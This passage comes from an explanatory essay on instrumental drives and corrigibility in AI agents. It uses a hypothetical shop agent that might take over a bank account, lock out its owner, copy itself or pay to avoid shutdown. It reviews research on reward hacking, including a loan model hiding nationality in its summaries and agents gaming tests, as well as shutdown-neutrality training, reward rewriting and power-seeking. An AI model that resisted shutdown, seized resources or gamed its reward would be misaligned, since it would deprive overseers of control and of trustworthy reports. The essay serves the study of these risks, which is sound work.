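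Carlsmith replies, as he did to the older arguments, that such a small gain justifies taking over only if doing so has almost no downside. He is right about the shop agent taking over the bank account in December. The agent already has a 99% chance of success, so a takeover makes sense only if it works more than 99% of the time. The limit does less to prevent steps that carry no risk, such as quietly doubling the cash reserve. And in March, when the agent has only a 75% chance of reaching its target, the limit makes almost no difference. A hard goal with a limit can give an agent as much use for resources as a goal without one.

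Developers could limit the search instead. A satisficing agent takes the first plan that is good enough and stops looking, so it would not search for the last half a percent. But the first good-enough plan might include locking the owner out. Jessica Taylor's 2015 proposal, quantilization, limits this risk. The agent might, for example, choose at random from the best tenth of the plans an ordinary shop manager would devise. If one in 10,000 of the managers' plans involves a lockout, the agent's chance of picking such a plan is at most one in 1,000 per choice. The risk adds up over a long task, and could reach about 5% in a year if the agent chooses a new plan every week. The agent will also rarely do much better than a very good manager.

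### Approval for each step

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a step gets credit for what follows from it. If renting a server in March leads to more profit in December, training makes the agent more likely to rent servers, whether or not anyone understands why it helped. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, proposed a method that removes this credit. Its full name is myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. The agent learns to maximize only the reward for its current action $a$ in situation $s$:

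$$r_{\text{MONA}} = r^{I}(s,a) + r^{A}(s,a)$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. The overseer must make this estimate without seeing what the action leads to. Greenblatt's idea of rating the shop agent's work hour by hour is similar. The overseer doesn't have to be able to run the shop, but must understand why a step would help.

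Farquhar and colleagues tested the method against reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward by doing something its designers wouldn't want. They used three settings and gave ordinary training and MONA the same rewards:

- **Writing code.** A language model wrote tests for a program and then a program to pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but very easy tests, which bad programs could pass. The MONA model earned less reward but wrote programs that did better on a separate set of good tests.
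- **Judging loans.** A language model summarized a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the summary. In the invented data, nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow did so 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summary, describing the same finances more harshly for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The MONA model did not, and it scored about as well as anyone could without using nationality.
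- **Pushing boxes.** In a small grid, the agent was supposed to push one box into a hole, at which point a camera would end the game. With ordinary training, it learned to block the camera and push in two.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports rates from the original team's published data for neural networks in the box game. After ordinary training, the networks cheated in 91.5% of games and behaved as intended in 7.7%. After MONA training, the rates were 0% and 99.9%. That test gave MONA perfect approval, computed from a policy that already played as intended. When Heath used an overseer that had learned from examples, the best agent still never cheated but behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath trained that agent for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and thinks too little training explains most of the failure.

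The approval also has to stay independent of results. When Farquhar and colleagues based the approval on the loan decisions that a frozen copy of the model then made, the agent went back to hiding nationality in its summaries.

The larger drawback is that MONA can't teach strategies that the overseer fails to recognize as good. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a 2016 move by the Go program AlphaGo that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. They had later agents in mind and didn't recommend MONA for the AI systems of 2025, which they thought developers could still monitor and correct. One such later agent might learn to make money by sending ransomware and then, because its developers penalize any malicious code they detect, learn to disguise the code.

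MONA would give the shop agent a reason to change the passwords only if the reviewer thought that was a good idea. The agent would still have a reason to make each step look better than it was, and it could keep any goals it had picked up in other training. Nobody knows how well it would run the shop. The language models in these tests took two steps and the box game allowed at most 50, whereas a year on Vending-Bench takes thousands of messages.

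### Indifference to when the run ends

*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) has the narrower aim of stopping agents from resisting shutdown, even if their other goals turn out badly. POST stands for "preferences only between same-length trajectories", where a trajectory is the agent's whole run up to its shutdown. An agent running a shop with this property prefers more profit to less when it compares two runs that end in the same month, but it has no preference between a run that ends in August and one that ends in December, whatever the profits. In practice, it chooses between those two at random.

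Thornley proves that POST, together with some conditions that competent agents should meet, leads to neutrality. A neutral agent never pays to change the probabilities of different run lengths, much as someone who doesn't care which ice cream they get won't pay to tilt a wheel of flavors. Suppose the shop agent could spend $500 on making its replacement harder:

| | Shutdown in August | Shutdown in December | Expected profit |
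|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 60% chance, $25,000 | 40% chance, $40,000 | $31,000 |
| Pay $500 | 10% chance, $24,500 | 90% chance, $39,500 | $38,000 |

An agent that maximizes expected profit pays the $500, but a neutral agent declines because paying would leave it $500 worse off whether it stops in August or in December. The neutral agent can still invest for the long term, because it behaves like a person who is certain they can't affect when they will die.

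It will also take risks that such a person might take. If false advertising would bring in an extra $1,000 by either date but make the owner likely to switch the agent off in August, the neutral agent runs the ads and then lets the owner switch it off. Thornley accepts this drawback because people can retrain an agent that doesn't resist. Neutrality also allows the agent to make copies of itself to answer customers' emails, though it wouldn't pay extra to hide them.

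In *Towards shutdownable agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) trained four language models to have this property. Each training question offered a choice between a shorter and a longer run, usually with a better and a worse piece of work available at each length. The reward depended on how good the chosen work was relative to the best available at that length, so longer runs earned no bonus. The reward also shrank when the model kept choosing the same length. The models learned to vary the length while nearly always choosing the better work.

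The researchers then tried a new kind of question. In one example, a model had a 65% chance of shutdown at an early date, when its work would score 3, and a 35% chance at a later date, when it would score 9. The model could write a script to manage its own running time, which would reduce the chance of early shutdown to 25% but lower its score by 2 points at either date. Its expected score would rise from 5.1 to 5.5. A neutral model should decline. The table gives the percentage of answers in which models accepted a loss to influence shutdown, after ordinary training and after training for neutrality.

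| Model | Main test: ordinary | Main test: neutral | Small gain: ordinary | Small gain: neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 87% | 68% | 71% | 45% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 98% | 93% | 91% | 73% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 86% | 66% | 76% | 48% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94% | 75% | 93% | 71% |

Training moved all four models in the right direction, but on the main test they still paid at least about two-thirds of the time. On the test with a small gain, two of the models fell below 50%, which would not have happened if training had only made their answers random. The models also still influenced shutdown in at least 95% of cases where doing so improved their work.

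Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, thinks the proposal gives up too much usefulness. Suppose an agent can collect one coin in a short game, or press a button that extends the game and collect 100. An ordinary agent presses the button, while an agent with Thornley's property presses it half the time and averages about 50 coins. The second agent still gets the maximum score for usefulness, because Cullen and colleagues compare it only with the best agent for each length of game. They acknowledge the difference and plan to test usefulness in the ordinary sense. The shop may lose less than this example suggests, since the owner can decide how long the agent runs. But the agent wouldn't spend a dollar to extend its own contract, even if the owner would have welcomed the extension.

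### Whether corrigibility is unnatural

Yudkowsky has long argued that corrigibility is "anti-natural", meaning that competent planning tends to work against it. If a rule blocks one route to a good planner's target, the planner looks for the next best route, which may be just as harmful. This problem is sometimes called the nearest unblocked neighbor. Suppose training has made the shop agent unwilling to lie, copy itself or change passwords. It could still sign a contract that lets the main supplier cancel if the owner ever replaces the agent, and report this truthfully. The contract breaks none of the three rules and could protect the agent's job as effectively as a new password would.

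He has also argued, much as Omohundro did, that powerful agents will come to maximize one consistent utility function. A rule against lying now, even to prevent five lies later, fits badly with this. Carlsmith answers that an agent with such a rule can be perfectly consistent at any one moment. Each day it cares about not lying that day, and the theorems don't forbid preferences that change over time in this way. He adds that the losses from inconsistency may be small, since people who want to be more successful usually gain more from exercise or a public speaking class than from making their preferences more consistent.

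Carlsmith takes the problem of unblocked routes more seriously. He agrees that rules about conduct get in the way of a long-term goal, and that an agent pursuing the goal hard enough will try to exploit any gap in them. He points out that even an AI with flawless human morals might, if it has a great many easy routes to power, find one that its morals permit.

Thorstad doubts that agents must be so inclined to resist shutdown. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when asked. In the same way, an agent could prefer to keep running the shop but prefer to stop if the owner asks. The owner's request is also evidence that continuing might do serious harm. These points answer the argument that any agent with something left to do will resist shutdown, but only for agents that already care about what people want or about the harm they might do.

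### What happens when new options appear

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their book that current training methods will give AIs a tangle of strange drives, and that the future such an AI would most prefer contains nothing people value. In a late-2025 essay on how human-like an AI's motivations must be for it to be safe, Carlsmith, who was about to start work at Anthropic, accepts much of this. He finds it plausible that AI motivations will be strange, and he grants that even a slightly wrong long-term goal leads to a terrible outcome if an AI pursues it hard enough. But he argues that to follow instructions safely, an AI needs to recognize and reject options such as locking people out, not to have perfect goals for the whole future.

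Carlsmith compares this to recognizing cats. A network whose concept of a cat differs a little from ours can still label nearly every photograph correctly. The difference matters much more if someone asks it for the most cat-like image possible. Similarly, an AI might care about something that isn't quite honesty but agrees with honesty in every situation it meets. He says he has seen arguments that slightly wrong goals are disastrous, but no similar argument about slightly wrong rules against seizing power.

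The disagreement is about whether a constraint still holds when the agent has options it has never seen. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligent AI to "constantly be in situations that are radically unlike its training environment", since it will have many more options. Carlsmith thinks this is possible but avoidable. Developers could make an AI more capable only while it has no dangerous options, then train and test it at its new level before giving it any. He also points out that good behavior in current models already carries over fairly well to new situations. Thorstad similarly argues that someone who has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes doesn't need a separate lesson about albino snakes.

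The comparison with photographs is imperfect because a network that labels cats doesn't choose its photographs, whereas a planner looks for the option that is best for its goal among those its constraints allow. That search leads it toward harmful options that the constraints fail to rule out. A small risk of misjudging each harmful option adds up when there are many, unless the planner understands something that applies to all of them. This is a reason to restrict an AI's dangerous options as well as shape its motives, as Carlsmith recommends. Even so, he calls it extremely dangerous to rely on strange motives to restrain an AI smarter than people.

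The experiment by Cullen and colleagues is a small test of this question, because the models' training included no choices where they could pay to change the odds of shutdown. Their indifference only partly carried over to such choices. The models were fairly small, and each was trained on 2,048 questions in a single pass, so longer training might work better. A shop agent with indifference no stronger than theirs would usually still pay the $500.

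## How training could create or prevent instrumental drives

Cullen and colleagues aimed to train indifference to shutdown. Training could also create a drive for resources or survival unintentionally, if it rewards success and resources help the agent succeed. Whether that happens depends on which of the agent's actions get credit.

### Text prediction gives no credit for later effects

A language model first learns to predict text that people have written. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training makes the token that actually came next more likely. The total penalty for a document with tokens $x_1$ to $x_T$ is

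$$-\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

When a language model is trained to predict a document, the earlier tokens it sees come from the document, whatever the model predicted. Suppose the model is halfway through a supplier's email. The rest would be easier to predict if it were all stock phrases, but the model's predictions can't change the email, so training doesn't reward the model for trying to steer it. Nor does training reward acquiring computing power that would improve later predictions. Some AI safety researchers therefore call such a model consequence-blind.

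A consequence-blind model can still imitate people who want power. Given the opening of a story about a ruthless tycoon, it will continue with what such a tycoon might do. But how much power-seeking it imitates depends on its training text and the prompt, not on how useful power would be for prediction.

The consequences of actions can also influence what a model learns when developers train it only to predict text. If they let a model run many simulated shops and train the next model only on the records of the successful ones, whatever helped those shops succeed becomes more common in the training text.

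### Credit for every step before a success

In outcome-based reinforcement learning, the model's actions do change what happens next, and a reward arrives at the end. Zhong, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *ProCAP*, describe a widely used method, Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. The developer runs the same task several times and compares each run's reward $R_i$ with the group's average $\bar{R}$, using the standard deviation $\sigma$ as the unit:

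$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar{R}}{\sigma}$$

Suppose two of eight simulated shops reach their profit target and get a reward of 1 each, while the other six fail and get 0. Each successful run then has an advantage of 1.62 and each failed run has −0.54, and this value is applied to every token the agent wrote during the run. If a successful run included an email that found a second supplier, a rude reply to a customer and a false report to the owner, training makes all three more likely.

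Over many runs, some of these mistakes cancel out, because rude replies also turn up in shops that fail. On average, an action gets no credit if it makes no difference to success, but it does get credit if it helps, whether or not anyone wanted it.

The effect can take many runs to show. Suppose the agent tries the harmful plan, which worked 90% of the time, in 1% of its runs. Its 10-point lead over the safe plan, which worked 80% of the time, would equal two standard errors after about 36 runs of the harmful plan, or about 3,600 runs in all. Identifying one helpful step within a run is harder still. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment, estimates that with 100 turns and a single success-or-failure reward, the signal-to-noise ratio for each action is roughly 100 times lower than in a one-turn task.

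For training to reward an action, the agent must also have a chance to take it and benefit from it. An agent that never rents a server in training gets no credit for renting one. Hiding a copy of itself brings the agent no advantage if no simulated owner ever considers replacing it.

Developers can judge an agent's steps as well as its final result. In the method that Zhong and colleagues propose, a second language model acts as a judge. It labels each turn for progress, use of available information and compliance with the task's requirements, without seeing later turns. A turn that breaks a core requirement, such as truthfulness or staying within its authorization, gets a raw credit of at most −0.9, however much progress it made. Agents trained with this combination of labels outperformed agents trained with GRPO alone by 4.1 points for a model with 4 billion parameters and 9.9 points for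 one with 9 billion. The method is limited as a safeguard against instrumental drives because the judge can penalize a false report only if it recognizes that the report is false, and because the credit for the final outcome is still added to the judge's score.

### How the horizon decides what pays

Suppose a resource costs 1 now and pays 2 after 50 steps. With a discount factor of $\gamma$, acquiring it is worthwhile if

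$$2\gamma^{50} > 1$$

A difference of 0.01 in the discount factor $\gamma$ can decide whether training rewards an investment. At $\gamma = 0.99$ the payoff is worth 1.21 today, so training favors acquiring the resource. At $\gamma = 0.98$ it is worth only 0.73, so training favors leaving the resource alone. The break-even point is about 0.986.

Developers who train agents for long tasks often have little room to use a low discount factor. If the only reward on Vending-Bench came at the end of a run of 3,000 messages, a discount factor of 0.99 would shrink its value at the start of the run to less than a trillionth, and the early steps would get practically no credit. *Harnessing Uncertainty* (2025) describes a setup for training language-model agents on long tasks with a reward only at the end and no discounting. In that setup, a resource is worth acquiring however long it takes to become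 useful, provided it does so before the run ends.

The length of a training run sets the horizon, which is how far ahead an action's effects can count toward reward. In runs of 40 steps, acquiring the resource above is a pure loss. Similarly, renting a server in August to secure the shop's profit in December is rewarded only if one run covers both months. Step-by-step approval, as in MONA, shortens the horizon further.

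The discount factor determines which actions training strengthens, but the trained agent does not necessarily discount its own future at the same rate. An agent trained in short runs might apply what it learned to a longer task.

### A habit, a subgoal or a procedure

Training that repeatedly rewards an agent for keeping cash could leave at least three different things in the network:

- **A habit.** The agent keeps two months' costs in the bank in situations that resemble its training.
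- **A subgoal pursued for its own sake.** The agent has come to want wealth, much as some people go on making money long after they have any use for it.
- **A general procedure.** The agent works out what would help with its present goal, and cash often does.

All three produce the same cash reserve in an ordinary year. They come apart when something changes.

| New situation | Habit | Subgoal | Procedure |
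|---|---|---|---|
| Cash loses a tenth of its value every month | Keeps the cash | Moves it into whatever holds its value | Buys stock if that helps the shop |
| A supplier offers computing credits, which the agent has never used | Ignores them | Collects them if it sees them as wealth | Collects them if the shop can use them |
| The shop has safely passed its target | Keeps the usual reserve | Keeps accumulating | Has little reason to accumulate more |
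| The owner asks for the reserve back | Depends on how familiar the request is | Has a reason to resist | Depends on its final goal |

The habit is the least worrying because it doesn't extend to new kinds of power. The subgoal is an instrumental drive in the full sense, and it would persist even if developers gave the agent a harmless task. The procedure is the consequentialist cognition that Soares and Yudkowsky had in mind. It needn't involve any standing desire for power, but it can find routes to power that never came up in training. A network could also contain a mixture of the three.

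### What reward does to a network

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Turner argued that reward strengthens the computations that led to it. He rejected the common claim that reinforcement learning produces agents that want reward. If that claim were true, any agent trained this way would have a motive to seize control of whatever issues the reward. Turner's argument later contributed to his doubts about the power-seeking theorems.

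His example is a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever it puts trash in a can. The reward strengthens the robot's ability to recognize trash and its tendency to pick it up. Later the robot may learn what the button does, but its training has not strengthened any tendency to act in order to get the button pressed. It could also foresee that if it pressed the button, it would learn to press buttons and leave the trash on the floor.

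People often argue that training selects for agents that earn high reward. Turner answered that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the goal in a maze is the only red object, selecting agents that get reward also selects agents that reach red objects.

This weakens the case for one route to power, but others remain possible. In a footnote to the essay, Quintin Pope remarks that the robot would probably want control of the button anyway, to stop people from changing its values. Turner also noted that when training covers tasks as different as mazes and sonnets, all of them could strengthen thoughts about reward, while each specific skill is strengthened only by its own task. The same reasoning applies to gathering resources, if resources help with most of the tasks.

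Turner's argument was mainly about policy-gradient methods, which include GRPO. He accepted that AIXI, a mathematical model of an idealized planner, would maximize its reward. According to *when is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer gwern disagreed with him about learned systems, arguing that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms.

In a follow-up, Turner withdrew one of his arguments. He had assumed that an agent wouldn't know about reward early in training, so training couldn't strengthen thoughts about it. But language models have read about reward before reinforcement learning begins. He now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, though he still predicts that ordinary training won't produce it spontaneously. He cites an Anthropic experiment in which researchers gradually nudged Claude toward rewriting its own reward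 function, and it did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials. Models often exploit badly written tests, for instance by hardcoding the expected answers, but he considers this an unintended way of doing the task rather than a desire for reward.

His correction matters for power too, because a language model's training data also includes text about cash reserves, hidden copies and machines that resist shutdown. Reinforcement learning can strengthen those ideas once the model starts to act on them, so it doesn't have to create them from nothing.

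### Goals that fit the training equally well

Turner's earlier theorems covered all possible reward functions, although training rules most of them out. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, considered only the training-compatible goal set, which contains every reward function for which the agent's behavior in training was the best possible.

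One example comes from the video game CoinRun. In training, the coin was always at the end of the level, so an agent could succeed with either the goal of reaching the coin or the goal of reaching the end. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

The proof concerns an agent in a situation it has never met, where it can shut down or carry on. Rearranging the rewards for states it never visited in training doesn't change how well the goal fits the training. Suppose a goal makes shutdown the best choice. Swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for some state the agent can keep revisiting gives another goal that fits equally well. Under the new goal, the agent collects the shutdown reward only once but can collect the other reward repeatedly, so carrying on is the better choice if it is patient enough.

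How patient it must be depends on how soon it can return. The agent's discounted number of visits has to exceed 1. For a state it reaches at step 50 and every 50 steps after that, the number is

$$\gamma^{49} + \gamma^{99} + \gamma^{149} + \dots = \frac{\gamma^{49}}{1-\gamma^{50}}$$

This is 1.55 at $\gamma = 0.99$ and 0.58 at $\gamma = 0.98$, so the threshold is again about 0.986. If $n$ states meet the condition, at least $n/(n+1)$ of the compatible goals favor avoiding shutdown, the same fraction as with entirely random rewards.

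Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent has learned a goal, and that this goal was chosen at random from those compatible with its training. They also assume finitely many states and actions, no negative rewards, and a high discount factor. Finally, they assume that the agent can't return from the new situation to any state it encountered in training.

The last assumption fails for the shop, because an agent that keeps its job in August goes back to ordinary trading. But this may not help the owner. If the agent learned in training to value ordinary trading, it has a reason to keep its job even without an argument that counts unfamiliar states.

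The argument depends mostly on the assumption of a random pick, which Thorstad rejects using his example of the albino snakes. He argues that networks learn features such as ownership and danger and apply them to new cases.

Thorstad is right that trained agents don't choose at random among all the goals that fit their training. But CoinRun shows that a network can learn a sensible feature that is the wrong one, and the agents that run past the coin are applying what they learned quite consistently. For the shop agent, "make a profit" and "make a profit for as long as the owner wants me to" fit equally well if no owner in training ever wanted the agent to stop. Developers can make training favor the second goal by including handovers and rewarding the agent for cooperating. Thorstad welcomes proposals to give agents more experience with shutdown requests.

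This remedy works less well if the agent knows it is in training. Ngo and colleagues, in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), argue that an agent with unwanted goals might behave well because it expects supervisors to penalize it otherwise. Training would then reward the good behavior and strengthen the goals behind it. An agent that hands over the shop out of respect for the owner and one that does so to avoid correction would get the same reward. An unwanted goal could survive training this way, but only if the agent already has the goal and understands its situation.

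### Imitation or consequentialism

Byrnes thinks we can infer what motives to expect in an AI from the source of its abilities. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, he notes that random actions would almost never produce a successful company or a new science, so an AI that does such things must have some way of finding the right actions. He knows of only two methods that could work at that level.

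Byrnes distinguishes two sources of competence in AI. One is imitation, in which an AI learns what skilled people would do and does the same, picking up much of people's ordinary decency along the way. The other is consequentialism, in which an AI chooses actions for their expected results. Byrnes expects this kind of AI to be ruthless unless someone discovers how to prevent it. He points to a long record of reinforcement learning agents exploiting any loophole that raised their score. An objective such as "it's bad to lie" easily turns into "it's bad to get caught lying".

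He believes that language models get nearly all their ability from imitation. *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), an earlier essay of his, illustrates this with invented numbers for a difficult mathematical proof. An untrained network would produce the proof with probability $10^{-50}$. Learning to predict text raises this to 0.1%, training on people's or AIs' ratings raises it to 1%, and reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers raises it to 30%. On a logarithmic scale, text prediction accounts for about 95% of the improvement. That scale makes the last stage look small, but that stage makes success 30 times as likely, which could be the difference between a useless agent and a useful one. Even a small change to the network could give it a new tendency to do whatever works.

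Byrnes expects that last stage to make models less trustworthy, because it rewards success by any means the checker accepts. He imagines a tradeoff in which models lose some decency as they gain competence. Better tests and oversight could reduce the loss for a given gain in competence, but he doesn't know whether they could eliminate it.

He therefore argues that if language models keep relying on imitation, they will never get far beyond what people have written, and some other kind of AI will. If developers do find a way to take language models that far, they will have to use consequentialism to do it. Either way, he concludes, superintelligence will be ruthless by default.

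### Whether human-like values would last

Some commenters on the essay accepted much of this but doubted the conclusion. They argued that a system built on imitation could become a consequentialist with human-like goals, and that most people are not ruthless, even though people pursue distant goals, invent things and run companies. One commenter thought it more likely than not that training for good character, continued alongside long-horizon reinforcement learning, would produce an AI like a very good scientist or entrepreneur with moral principles, but was less confident about superintelligence.

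Byrnes replied with a thought experiment in which someone seals millions of language models in a box with a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years, then opens it to find whole new sciences. Some process in the box must have selected which new ideas to keep. If the models kept whatever seemed right to them, he argued, their errors would accumulate. If they tested ideas against some objective, that objective would shape them more and more, until little remained of what they had learned from people.

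The critics' best answer to Byrnes's claim that the objective must eventually take over completely is that the values a system starts with can influence what it learns next. People interpret new experiences through what they already care about, and they often notice when success at a subgoal has harmed something more important. Developers could also keep adding character training as the system learns. But nobody has shown that the original values would keep their influence through centuries of learning, or even through a year of training on profit.

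AI results in mathematics have since made it hard to defend a version of Byrnes's view that limits language models to small variations on human work. In January 2026, Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that models were starting to make progress on unsolved problems. By that autumn, AI systems had proved some of the most famous open conjectures, and they could not have copied those proofs because nobody had written them before.

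The proofs of these conjectures don't meet the standard set by his sealed box. The systems started with centuries of human mathematics, and a proof can be checked at every step, which gives reinforcement learning an unusually reliable reward. He could therefore count the proofs as evidence for the second half of his dilemma, in which language models go further by drawing on consequentialism. But if heavy reinforcement learning produces models that are great at mathematics and still considerate, the link he draws between consequentialism and ruthlessness looks weaker.

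Mathematics is still a poor place to look for that link. A theorem prover gains little from deceiving anyone, and Yudkowsky conceded in 2021 that a system might prove very hard theorems without becoming agentic.

Byrnes named some results that would trouble him. He would definitely be confused if a company skipped text prediction, trained a model purely by reinforcement learning with checked answers, and the model wasn't ruthless. He would probably be confused if a model trained so heavily that its written reasoning no longer resembled any language still behaved well. And he might be confused by successes that the original text predictor would have had almost no chance of producing, such as a one in $10^{100}$ chance. The last test is the closest to the new mathematics, but it depends on the predictor's probability of finding a proof, which can't be inferred from the theorem's fame.

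### Many motives instead of one

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, objects to a different step. He describes the usual argument as a claim about generalization: developers train a model on many tasks, power helps with all of them, and the model learns either to want power (the subgoal above) or to reason about each task in a way that leads to power (the procedure above).

Amodei calls this a vague argument that people have mistaken for proof. He says it assumes that models are "monomaniacally focused on a single, coherent, narrow goal", which isn't what his company sees in practice. In his view, models pick up a wide range of human-like motives and personalities from text. Later training mostly selects among these, and can also teach a model how to do a task, so the model doesn't have to derive every method from the goal.

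Some readers answered that current models lack the tendency only because they are still fairly weak. They argued that seeking power works in markets, war and evolution, so an AI that never does it will lose to one that does. Others defended Amodei's position with the example of a programming agent, which might correctly infer that taking over the world would raise the chance of finishing its software. If training has shaped the agent to write code, and not to maximize the chance that code gets written, it won't act on that inference. People are often like this, and experts in established fields rely heavily on trained judgment. But landing people on the Moon also took a great deal of explicit reasoning about means and ends, and running a shop through a year of unexpected events probably takes both trained judgment and explicit reasoning.

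The point about competition could be true even if Amodei is right about how today's models work. His objection also has a gap, because an agent with several goals can still benefit from power. A shop agent with the goals of profit, praise and tidy accounts could use the owner's password to pursue all three. Having many motives protects the owner only if some of them, such as honesty or respect for the owner's wishes, count against taking the password.

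Amodei thinks that some of the strange behavior that training produces will be coherent and persistent, that coherence increases as models learn to complete longer tasks, and that some of this behavior will be destructive. A model might seek power because it has absorbed the personality of a power-hungry character from fiction. Such a model would want the rented server even when it didn't help the shop, but a planner wouldn't. Developers could tell them apart by varying how useful the server is and recording when the agent rents it.

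## Resource gathering and tool use in game-playing and simulated-body agents

A game's code specifies the whole reward, so researchers can check whether an agent has acquired a goal that the designers did not reward. If a game rewards an agent only for staying hidden and the agent learns to move boxes, training has made moving boxes a means of hiding. If the game also rewards the agent for each box, the result is much less informative. The best-known experiments of this kind date from before 2025, and in two of them the designers rewarded agents for gathering resources.

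### Hiders who lock away the ramps

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained teams of round simulated agents at OpenAI to play hide-and-seek in a space with walls, three to nine movable boxes and two ramps. At each step, the hiders gained a point if no seeker could see any of them and lost a point otherwise. The seekers' score was the reverse. The only other scoring rule was a penalty for going too far outside the play area. Agents could grab objects and lock them in place, and only the team that had locked an object could unlock it. Each game lasted 240 steps, and for the first 40% of them the seekers couldn't move and neither team scored.

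At first the agents simply ran away and chased each other. Five more strategies followed as each team adapted to the other:

| Strategy | Team | Games played by then |
|---|---|---|
| Build a fort from boxes and lock them | Hiders | 25 million |
| Use a ramp to climb into the fort | Seekers | 100 million |
| Take the ramps to the edge of the area and lock them | Hiders | 110–130 million |
| Climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the fort | Seekers | 380 million |
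| Lock every spare box before building the fort | Hiders | more than 380 million |

The reward function didn't include boxes or ramps, so all five strategies contain subgoals that earned no reward themselves. Locking the ramps comes closest to what Omohundro and Bostrom predicted. The hiders have no use for a ramp, and locking one helps them only because the seekers can't use it. They also lock the ramps before scoring starts, so they learned to spend time on something that brings reward later.

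The agents needed 31.7 billion time steps, or 34 hours of training on OpenAI's computers, to reach the stage of locking the ramps. Runs that used much less data for each update never reached that stage. When the researchers removed the inner walls and most of the random variation between games, the agents developed only two strategies.

In another version of the game, the hiders had to protect 50 pellets of food, and their score depended only on how much the seekers ate. The hiders used the time when the seekers couldn't move to push them into a corner and wall them in with boxes. The researchers had expected them to build a large fort around the food. Walling in the seekers is a small example of the fourth premise in Soares's argument, that whoever stands between a system and its target becomes an obstacle to remove. It is also an easy case, because the teams' interests were directly opposed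 and the seekers couldn't resist.

These agents' skill at getting past obstacles was fairly narrow, whereas Yudkowsky expected such skill to be general. Baker and colleagues trained them further on five new tasks with the same kinds of objects. On three, they learned faster and ended up with better scores than agents without hide-and-seek experience. But they learned to build a shelter around a cylinder slightly more slowly than networks that started from scratch, even though hiders had spent most of their training building shelters. Baker and colleagues think the networks had learned skills in a tangled form that was hard to reuse.

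### Gold in Dota 2 and diamonds in Minecraft

Dota 2 is a video game in which two teams of five heroes try to destroy each other's base. A match lasts about 45 minutes, or 20,000 steps for an AI player. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions in April 2019 after ten months of training. Players collect gold to buy items that make their heroes stronger, so gold is a resource much like the shop agent's cash.

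OpenAI Five's designers rewarded it directly for collecting gold, so it didn't have to discover that gold is useful. Each unit of gold a hero gained added 0.006 points to its reward, even if the hero later lost the gold, and winning the match added 5. Gaining 833 gold was therefore worth about as much to a hero as winning, before adjustments for time, teammates and opponents. The designers also rewarded experience and health and penalized death. The network didn't have to learn what gold was for, because ordinary software decided which items to buy.

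Better evidence comes from a smaller run in which the researchers rewarded only winning and extended the agent's horizon from three minutes to an hour. The agent learned to beat a scripted opponent consistently, but needed much more training than an agent with the detailed rewards. It coordinated fights well late in the match but was weaker at the start. Since players spend much of the early game building up gold and experience, the agent may have been worst at gathering resources.

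The same caution applies to Minecraft, where finding a diamond takes many steps. A player has to chop wood, make planks and sticks, build a crafting table, make a wooden pickaxe and then a stone one, smelt iron in a furnace, and make an iron pickaxe that can break diamond ore. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) introduced the third version of Dreamer, the first system to find a diamond without human examples or a planned series of lessons. *Nature* published the work in 2025 as *Mastering Diverse Control Tasks through World Models*.

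Dreamer's designers gave it one point for the first of each of 12 items, from a log to the diamond, so they directly rewarded the steps that look like instrumental goals. They also gave it 0.01 points for each heart of health it recovered and took away the same amount for each heart it lost. Extra copies of an item earned nothing, so Dreamer had to learn a modest amount of unrewarded resource gathering. An iron pickaxe, for example, takes three iron ingots, and only the first earned a point.

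Dreamer's discount factor shows why the intermediate rewards mattered. Scientific American (2025) reports that expert players need 20 to 30 minutes to find a diamond, and 20 minutes is 24,000 steps of the game. Dreamer discounts future reward by a factor of 0.997 per step, so a reward 1,000 steps away counts for

$$0.997^{1000} \approx 0.05$$

of its full value, and a diamond 24,000 steps away counts for practically nothing. With a point for each new item, the agent always had a reward within reach. Even so, after 100 million steps, or about nine days on one graphics processor, Dreamer found diamonds in only 0.4% of its games, although all ten training runs had found at least one.

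Dreamer uses a world model during training to predict what its actions might lead to, but while playing it picks each action directly, without looking ahead. A learned policy can therefore carry out a long series of intermediate steps toward a goal without searching as it acts. The Sokoban network, by contrast, formed plans as it played.

*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) describes a successor, Dreamer 4, which learned from a fixed collection of recorded play instead of playing the game itself. This is a useful way to train a robot that can't safely learn by trial and error. When the researchers tested whether Dreamer 4 could obtain diamonds, they gave it a fixed sequence of prompts, one for each task along the way. People chose these subgoals and their order, so the test can't show whether the agent would have found them on its own.

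### Removing a rival when apples are scarce

In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017), Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues studied a game called Gathering, in which two agents pick apples on a small map. Each apple is worth one point and grows back after a set time. The agents can also fire a beam, and two hits remove the other player for a while. A hit doesn't directly change either player's score.

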